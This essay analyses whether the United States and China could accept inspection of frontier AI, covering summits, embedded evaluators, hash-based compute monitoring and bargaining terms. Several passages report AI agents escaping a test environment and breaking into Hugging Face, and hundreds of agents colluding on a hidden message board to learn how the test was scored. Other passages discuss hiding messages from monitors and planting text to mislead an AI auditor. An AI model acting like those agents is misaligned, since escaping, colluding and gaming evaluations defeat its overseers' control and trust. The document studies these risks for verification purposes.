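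AI systems that do AI research could move the two sides from one of these positions to another within months, but the race models leave this out. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each side's capability at the start. In Stafford and Trager's model, both sides have the same chance of making a discovery in every period, however much they already know, and Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed. If a leader seven months ahead automated its research and doubled its speed while the laggard kept its pace, the lead six months later would be 13 months of the laggard's work. At four times the speed, it would be 25 months.

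A leader that expects this has the same reason to refuse inspection as one with a decisive lead, even while its own lead is modest. A laggard that fears it should accept inspection now, on worse terms than it would otherwise take. An agreement that also limited automated research might still suit both, but inspectors are least able to check that activity.

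## What have the United States, China and the AI companies accepted so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to any inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, but had picked the evaluators themselves.

### Three summits

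The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's visit to Beijing in May lists new boards for trade and investment, a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft and several concessions on farm goods, but nothing on AI. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers". China may have been keener to publicise the talks because they present the two countries as equals, which flatters the one that is behind.

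The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Leaving AI to trade officials makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on chips or tariffs, but those officials could not design an inspection.

Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. Under the seventh point, the governments would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. None of the eight points would let one side check the other through declarations, tests or visits.

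The White House announced the same dialogue and channel, but said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list uses the word "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries last.

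On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side would inspect the other's unreleased models, and they probably wouldn't share their tests either. If CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gave Beijing its private questions, Chinese developers could train their models on them and the scores would no longer mean much.

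Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement, so the public evidence for it is mainly Bessent's word.

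The governments had promised a separate session of the AI dialogue for November, but neither account of Shenzhen includes one. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The military promise would be very hard to inspect, because an inspector would need to see command systems and their software, and either side could change the software after the inspector left. But it may not need much inspection. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own, so each has reasons to keep the promise whatever the other does. By contrast, either side could gain by being the only one to break a limit on training frontier models. The military agreement, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition", is therefore poor evidence of what either government would accept on frontier AI.

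### Warnings that nobody can check

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to monitoring each other. As Bessent described it, either side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

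Some people on the Chinese side want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved in the talks and set out what the November session could settle (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The governments would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report.

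The Chinese proposal includes a penalty for failing to report an incident, but no inspectors. Such a penalty only works if the other side can discover the failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that its rival has a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported one. The penalty would have to exceed 20 units to make reporting the better choice. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty just above 4 units would be enough.

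During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A foreign government would have been much less likely to notice if the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers.

A government that reports that a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company also tells its rival roughly how good the model is at hacking. The leader might prefer to keep that secret, and a laggard might not want to admit that it had lost control of a model. Either could decide that an incident was not quite serious enough to report, and a vaguer definition of a serious incident would make that easier.

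### What American leaders object to

Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent made a similar argument in June, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026)). In November he said that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

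These are objections to a limit itself, so they would remain even if inspections leaked nothing. But they don't rule out every limit. If Beijing actually complied with a freeze, the United States would keep the lead Bessent wants to preserve, at least in models. He would have to oppose only limits that let China catch up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American companies should slow down, and has written two essays about how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress since the summer. Second, within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical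 levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. Amodei rejects a general pause and wants the United States to keep its lead.

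In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei restated the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The essay outlines American legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

If such a wait delayed American companies by two or three months with each new generation of models while Chinese companies carried on, a seven-month lead would disappear after roughly three or four generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, since American companies could keep working with their older models during the wait, and some Chinese progress depends on copying American models. A long lead lets Washington slow down a few times without knowing what Beijing is doing, but after that it would need verification.

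The export controls have the same purpose in Amodei's plan, because they preserve the lead that makes slowing down feasible. But they also withhold what China would most obviously want in return for joining. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such rewards are the reason a state complies at all. Amodei's company also competes with Chinese developers, so the controls serve its commercial interests as well as its safety argument.

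Former officials have also argued for dialogue because of what Washington would learn. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, described it as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", according to Chow. Chu was arguing for American access to information about China, which is not evidence that Americans would accept the same scrutiny.

Letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres also became politically harder in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over an affair with a woman whom US security services suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe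 that company or national secrets were compromised.

### What Beijing objects to

Chinese officials talk mostly about who takes part in AI and who makes the rules. In September a reporter asked Guo whether a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model of governance than to China's. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian wants the talks to include China fully and to hear from more countries. Trump opposes global rules, so the two governments disagree about the forum before they discuss the content of any rules.

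On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or build closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

On the same day, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would give Beijing little incentive to accept inspectors.

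Chinese scholars and commentators see the invitation to talks and the restrictions as connected. Fudan University's commentary on the May summit calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, though writers there also see American policy as a search for control points. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

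If Chinese officials believed the commentators, they would have a reason to invite inspectors. In the earlier bargaining example, a laggard that is closer behind than its rival thinks gains when inspectors publish the size of the gap. Beijing has not publicly asked for inspections, but that doesn't prove the gap is wide, because even a strong laggard may fear what inspectors would learn about its chips and foreign data centres.

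| Who | What they said | What they object to |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Guardrails could cost the United States its leadership | The limit |
| Bessent | American laboratories must keep their lead | A limit that lets China catch up |
| Amodei | Verifying that authoritarian governments comply is difficult | Relying on inspection, because it may not work |
| Amodei | Washington should hold the line on export controls | Relaxing the chip controls |
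| Chinese foreign ministry | The UN should be the main channel | American control of the rules |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Nobody should build closed, exclusive circles | Exclusion from supply chains |
| Chinese commentators | Curbs will speed up Chinese self-sufficiency | The chip controls |

Only Amodei's point about verification concerns inspection, and he worries that inspectors would learn too little. None of these people complained that inspectors would learn too much, although that is the main reason to refuse inspection in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

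The theory could still be right. Neither government's account of the summits mentions a proposal for inspectors, so nobody has had to reject one. Cold War officials also put such fears mostly in secret papers, while their governments publicly offered inspections. Washington is making no such offer now. It may have no inspection plan, or it may worry that Beijing would accept one.

### The evaluators inside American companies

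Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They are meant to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge whether its models and training processes are safe. They need access similar to an employee's, because tests of a finished model show little about how the company trained it.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026),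 each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

METR had already used such access to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored (METR, August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This is encouraging because verifying limits on automated AI research would also mean reconstructing what large numbers of agents had done. But METR knew which incident to investigate, whereas an inspector looking for a forbidden project would first have to find it among all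 of a company's other work.

The arrangements also provide some evidence about trade secrets. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly, and each company has accepted the risk to its secrets. I suggested earlier that companies might resist an inspectorate that held secrets from all of them, but these two, at least, will tolerate one they trust.

The companies have good reasons to trust METR that don't apply to a foreign government's inspectors. METR doesn't sell competing models, and if one of its staff passed on a training method, the company could end the arrangement and go to court. A Chinese inspector would work for a government that wants its own laboratories to catch up, and an American company could do little about a leak once the inspector was back in Beijing. A company in Hangzhou would have similar reasons to distrust an American inspector. METR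 can therefore see a great deal while m, the harm from leaked information in the earlier worked example, stays near zero. An American company could give METR almost complete access and still reasonably refuse a Chinese inspector who asked to see much less.

The companies also keep more control than an inspected state could expect. They chose their evaluators, OpenAI agreed the scope of the work in advance, and both companies can remove material from reports. Under a treaty between rivals, each side would suspect that a redacted passage could hide a violation. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission may also be reluctant to embarrass it, although Anthropic's lack of a veto reduces that problem.

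Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, which suggests how a stricter system could work. Banks don't choose their supervisors, who see the confidential records of competing banks and have to keep them secret. This works because banks and supervisors are subject to the same legal system, whereas the United States and China have no common authority that could punish an inspector for leaking secrets.

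Companies that volunteer are also a skewed sample, because a developer gains more from admitting evaluators if it expects a good report. Amodei argues that Anthropic can get competitors to copy its safety practices by offering better ones first, and concedes that this works best for the leading company. A trailing developer would give up as much staff time and face the same delays, but have less influence over the others. The fact that two of the strongest companies have volunteered is therefore weak evidence of what a company struggling to keep pace would accept. A law would be a better test. Amodei's November outline would require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, including developers that would rather not have them.

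Chinese developers have mostly offered a different kind of openness, which is to publish their models' weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek do this, so they can't choose who tests their released models or redact the results. In that respect they have accepted more than Anthropic or OpenAI. But outsiders can't tell from the weights which chips trained a model, how much computing power the developer used, whether the model learned from American models' answers, or what stronger model the developer has kept back.

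An agreement on frontier AI would have to cover those hidden facts. METR's staff may be able to see some of them at Anthropic, but they don't report to Beijing, and Washington can't learn them by testing Kimi K3. Each group of companies has opened up in the way that hurts its business least. American developers sell access to their models without releasing them, while Chinese developers give their models away to attract users but don't disclose the details of how they made them.

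## Which inspection terms could both sides accept?

A government that refuses inspection to protect its secrets might accept a less revealing one. If it refuses instead because the limit would keep it in second place, it needs a different limit or something in return. Negotiators can offer both kinds of concession, but most concessions to one side require the other to give something up.

### Checking the work without seeing it

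Under the INF Treaty, a sensor at a Soviet factory gate told American inspectors whether a missile was banned and almost nothing else about it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that could do something similar at a data centre. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from a hash, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches. Combined with Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), the procedure has four steps:

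1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world hashes whatever passes through. It also overwrites spare fields in the data's packaging and evens out its timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.
2. The monitor receives only the hashes. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can see that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
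4. Later, the monitor picks hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed computing cluster, which re-runs the work and reports whether it matches what the operator declared.

The number of checks needed depends on how small a violation the monitor wants to catch, not on how busy the site is. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would expose it 96 percent of the time. If it misreported one in a hundred, about 300 checks would do nearly as well.

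A failed check is useful only if the operator can't explain it away. Two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that current software gives identical results if the monitor knows the relevant settings, so an operator couldn't blame a mismatch on these effects. The finding covers running finished models, not training them.

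Both governments would supply machines for the re-runs and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, Cankaya explains that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and failed with all but the simplest chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could instead build the casing that protects the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make the casing secure.

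The procedure mainly addresses the leader's fear of exposing its methods, because inspectors never see code or data. But it only works if nobody can run a cable around the device, so cameras or guards have to watch the building. Anyone who inspects the hardware will also see which chips it contains, so a laggard with smuggled chips would still object.

The device has other gaps. It is designed for services to outside customers, and it would stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of hidden work but not from doing that work. When a reader pointed out that a government could build data centres the monitor didn't know about, Cankaya agreed and said the remedies were more political than technical. In June 2026 the device was still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

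Inspectors who enter the building could limit what they see by visiting only some of the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. If a site ran forbidden work on 50 of its 1,000 racks, inspectors who chose 60 racks at random and could recognise the work would have about a 96 percent chance of finding some of it, without seeing the other 940 racks. Sampling helps hide how the whole site is used, but it protects trade secrets much less, because an inspector who has seen how a company connects its chips in one rack has probably seen how it connects them in every rack.

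### How ready the methods are

Ordinary inspection visits need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It is not yet feasible to carry out the most thorough kind of audit, which would include short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

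In August 2026, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot for re-running sampled work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The company Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to break. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal least, because they convince someone mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full cryptographic proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Their faster method checks a few randomly chosen steps of the computation, which gives statistical confidence rather than proof.

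Power meters are simple to install but hard to interpret. A monitor could re-run the declared work on its own machines to learn how much energy it should need, then compare that with the meter reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) acknowledges that no verifier can do this today, and the meter would never show what kind of hidden work had used any extra energy.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What a monitor could learn besides compliance |
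|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Chip types, layout, anything else in view |
| Re-running sampled work | Pilot on one rack | How much data the site handles, and when |
| Full cryptographic proof | Too slow for large models | When the developer updates its models |
| Power meters | Hard to interpret | How busy the site is |

### What a pass can still give away

Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if the monitor asks often enough. Suppose a monitor can ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing power, and can choose the amount each time. Each answer can halve the range of possibilities, so ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Cankaya's draft allows a smaller leak of this kind. Someone inside the system could trigger faults on purpose, and each fault would give the monitor one yes-or-no answer, so the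 two sides would have to agree how many faults to tolerate.

Daley says a good check should have "filterability", meaning that it separates the answer about compliance from other information and lets the inspected side confirm what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Daley wants the inspecting body to state in advance what each instrument could reveal, to test how much information leaks when a monitor repeats its questions or combines the answers with other sources, and to limit how long it keeps data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley warns that this doesn't show the same could be done across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

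*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system that lets an AI company prove to customers that it ran the promised model, and lists what the proofs still reveal. Besides what customers can already see, the list includes the timing of model updates and a public log of outages. Daley expects similar facts to reveal how fast a laboratory is working and how reliable its chips are. The system deliberately omits any running count of requests, which would show how much the service was used.

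Cankaya's procedure partly answers Daley's worry that better software will draw more from stored records, because the monitor holds only hashes and the operator holds the data. Better software could re-examine the operator's archive, but only inside the sealed cluster. Cankaya counts this later re-examination as an advantage, since a cheater would have to evade tools that don't exist yet. The number and timing of the hashes might still show how busy a site was, and the archive would be a tempting target for spies. No agreement can limit what intelligence agencies deduce from satellite images, hiring or publications.

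Both sides can reach a deal even with some leakage. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal was possible when the leakage rate m was 3, but one was possible when m was 2. A moderate reduction in leakage could therefore be enough if both governments believed in it. Beijing would probably want its own red team as well as Lucid's before it believed in the reduction.

There is some interest in mutually acceptable terms on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between American, Chinese and European researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop mechanisms that both trust. Its conclusion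 is cautious because the methods vary in maturity and still need testing with companies and public authorities.

### Who would deliver the verdict

A third party would protect both sides' secrets and bluffs if it reported only whether each site had passed. Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the two governments would run jointly. It would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for a visit on agreed terms if the evidence suggested a violation. Equal treatment would also matter, as it did in Johnson's 1967 offer, so the joint inspectors would have to work in both countries' data centres.

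International inspectorates already work on a large scale. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that about 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Centre's researchers studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and expect an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing models. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that who inspects depends mainly on whether a treaty has two members or many, but that international bodies play an outsized role in treaties between adversaries. They would start with each government overseeing its own laboratories. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think independent auditors could check limits on AI development.

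Governments may not believe the secretariat is neutral, just as Iraq distrusted UNSCOM. Many of the people who understand frontier training well enough to inspect it have worked for American or Chinese companies, and a secretariat without them would struggle to judge what it saw. In their draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would instead have a technical body pass what it collected to both governments, which could judge the evidence for themselves. That would suit a government worried mainly about cheating, but it would leak most of the information that a compliance-only report protects.

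A compliance-only report also becomes inadequate once a check fails. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether a cheat, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray caused it. As an invented example, suppose inspectors check 3,200 records a month at each of 100 sites, and one honest record in 100,000 fails by accident. They would get about three false alarms a month. If the secretariat ignored them, a cheat could hide among them. If it treated each one as a violation, the treaty would soon collapse. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how much more an operator must reveal after each failure, and a state that feared leakage would object to these further disclosures.

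An AI system might be a better third party than a person. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes a sealed environment in which a model reads both sides' private data, can give only answers from an agreed list, and retains nothing afterwards. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines a company's files inside a secure processor and signs a verdict without releasing them. The auditor could judge whether a program does what its description claims, which a mathematical proof can't easily do. Enforcing rules on AI research would require this kind of judgment. But models met the necessary conditions only partly in 2025, and the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on a model. Each would suspect a model from the other's country of hidden loyalties. A company might also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. Running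 one model from each country, and calling in people when the models disagreed, would reduce the suspicion but not the risk from planted text.

### Terms that differ for each side

None of these methods would help a laggard whose real objection is to the limit. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise a leader could make. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps developing AI but promises not to use it to threaten other states, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no state may get too far ahead.

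Leaders would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. A laggard has good reason to refuse it, because by the time someone invented a threatening technology that the treaty hadn't foreseen, the laggard would be too weak to renegotiate. Checking the guarantee might also eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect laggards to press for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have leverage.

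To get the laggard to accept inspections, the leader could share its best models by running them on the laggard's own protected chips, where the laggard could use them privately but not copy the weights. The leader would lose exclusive use of its main advantage, and the laggard might need to break into only one chip to steal the model. Alternatively, each side could get a veto over the other's largest new training runs, or even the power to switch off much of the other's computing. A laggard could use that power to bargain for a slowdown or for technology, but the leader's main rival would then be able to stop the leader's AI in a crisis.

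Unequal limits on growth would be easier to understand. Suppose the United States starts with seven times China's computing power, and a treaty lets American capacity grow by 10 percent a year and Chinese capacity by 50 percent. The ratio would fall to about 2.8 after three years, and the two would be level after a little more than six. The laggard could see that it would catch up, and the leader would know how fast its lead would shrink. However, the leader would bear nearly all the restraint and would want to leave the treaty before the two were level. The right to grow would also be worth little to China if it couldn't make or buy the chips.

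Negotiators can also divide an agreement into stages. A fairer sequence than the Baruch Plan's would start with facts that are already partly visible, such as the size of large data centres, and move to more sensitive access only after the other side had delivered something of similar value. Daley would start even earlier, with joint tests of the instruments, possibly through parallel national or unofficial exercises, before either government had taken a position on a treaty. The drawback for the leader is delay, because the early stages constrain the laggard very little.

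Daley's warning scheme could replace a cap. Either side could go ahead with a declared training run if it allowed monitoring, so China could keep trying to catch up and the agreement wouldn't lock in its rank. The leader could no longer surprise its rival but would lose none of its work. Daley suggests gradual penalties for violations, such as closer inspections or suspended access to the other side's market. He admits that computing power is not a permanent guide to capability, partly because a reasoning model can gain new abilities by spending more computing power on each question, without a new training run.

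### Paying the laggard

Access to chips is the most obvious thing to offer a state in return for accepting inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states with certified oversight of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Auditors would use a registry to track the chips and check that none had gone missing. A laggard that accepted inspection would get the means to catch up, and would lose its supply if it later expelled the inspectors.

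Washington has already given away some of this bargaining power. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and approved the more powerful H200 that December. It could have asked for inspections. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) adds that the United States got little in return and that China didn't want the chips. To get inspectors in, Washington would therefore have to offer chips better than the H200, and those are the ones it least wants to sell.

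The strongest argument against trading away export controls for inspections is that chips strengthen a rival permanently, while inspections can end at any time. The argument for the trade is that the controls may lose their value anyway. Tech Policy Press reports that China is funding several ways around them, and that hopes of freezing the gap with export restrictions have repeatedly proved too optimistic. If that is right, Washington should trade the controls for something while they still hurt China. Beijing might not trust the offer, though, because the administration has been loosening controls while Congress tries to tighten them. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds expect a middle path between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly. Such a partial easing may not be enough to persuade Beijing to accept inspections.

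Sharing discoveries is another possible incentive. In Stafford and Trager's model, it could keep the laggard out of the race when the gap between the two sides is a certain size, but it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept it. A more limited version would share only general findings. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that frontier companies in both countries probably already know the industry's main technical measurements, so publishing them wouldn't change the balance. If so, publishing them would also give Beijing little incentive.

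### Threatening the laggard

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), argue that China will never agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The threat would make refusal more expensive without removing the laggard's objection. It might work on a government that preferred a fair agreement to losing the trade and held out only because it hoped to catch up first. The Council on Foreign Relations also recommends pressure, arguing that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind and thinks it can close the gap.

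The threat has to be believable, and recent events make it less so. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the U.S. administration held back new controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. Nine days before Salib and Goldstein published their plan, The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported that the two governments had extended the truce by two months.

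Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting trade would cost the United States 20 and that Washington values an AI deal at 15. Carrying out a threat to cut trade would then cost more than the deal is worth, even if Beijing gave in, and Beijing would know it. If Washington valued the deal at 60, the threat would be worth carrying out if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. The threat's credibility therefore depends on how much Washington itself wants a limit. Trump and Bessent have both said they don't want to risk the American lead, so Beijing would have reason to think Washington doesn't want one much.

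China can also retaliate. According to Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, Beijing tightened export licences for rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need, after Washington warned companies in May 2025 against using Huawei chips. It expanded the licensing that autumn after new American controls. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* attributes the failure of trade pressure on China to this retaliation and to rerouted supply chains. Throttling might also get Beijing to sign without giving it any reason to comply. Iraq stopped cooperating once it believed that sanctions would continue whatever it did, so Washington would have to promise to restore trade when inspectors found China in compliance, and keep that promise.

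### One package, worked through

Suppose negotiators put the most promising of these terms into one agreement lasting three years:

- Each government declares every training run above an agreed size a month before it starts, wherever in the world it takes place. There is no ceiling.
- Devices like Cankaya's send hashes from the declared sites to a joint secretariat. Both sides supply machines for the re-runs, and the governments learn only whether each site passed. The treaty fixes the questions in advance.
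- The secretariat records the total computing power of each site, but not the chips' models or serial numbers.
- Washington licenses an agreed number of better chips in 12 quarterly instalments, which stop if China expels the secretariat.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Shows | Timing and size of its largest runs; total computing power | The same, including runs at foreign data centres |
| Learns | Where China trains its models and how much computing power it has | When the next large American run will start |
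| Gives up | Surprise; some of its chip controls; evidence about smuggling | Secrecy about its foreign sites; any bluff about its computing power |

The leader's methods stay inside the sealed clusters if the devices work. The laggard reveals how much computing power it has, but no longer has to identify smuggled chips. Delivering the chips in instalments limits what Washington could lose, since China would have only a twelfth of them if it quit after the first delivery. China would also get more chips and face no ceiling, so the agreement wouldn't bind it to second place. The agreement doesn't address hidden data centres, which both governments would still have to look for with satellites and spies.

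Automated research is harder to deal with. An American company could use thousands of AI agents to improve its methods without starting a run above the threshold, and Beijing would learn of the breakaway only when the results appeared, so it would want the agreement to cover research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, informally ranked by likely benefit and by drawbacks, including loss of privacy. Any that required reading a company's instructions to its agents would revive the leader's objection to inspection.

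One claim on Amodo's list could be the basis for a compromise. Inspectors could check that a company's internal research is done by a particular model that has passed agreed tests, without looking at the research itself. This would give Beijing some control over how capable the agents were, but not over how many the company ran. Washington would have to accept a limit on the tools its companies use to stay ahead, and it would refuse if it expected those tools to make its lead decisive.
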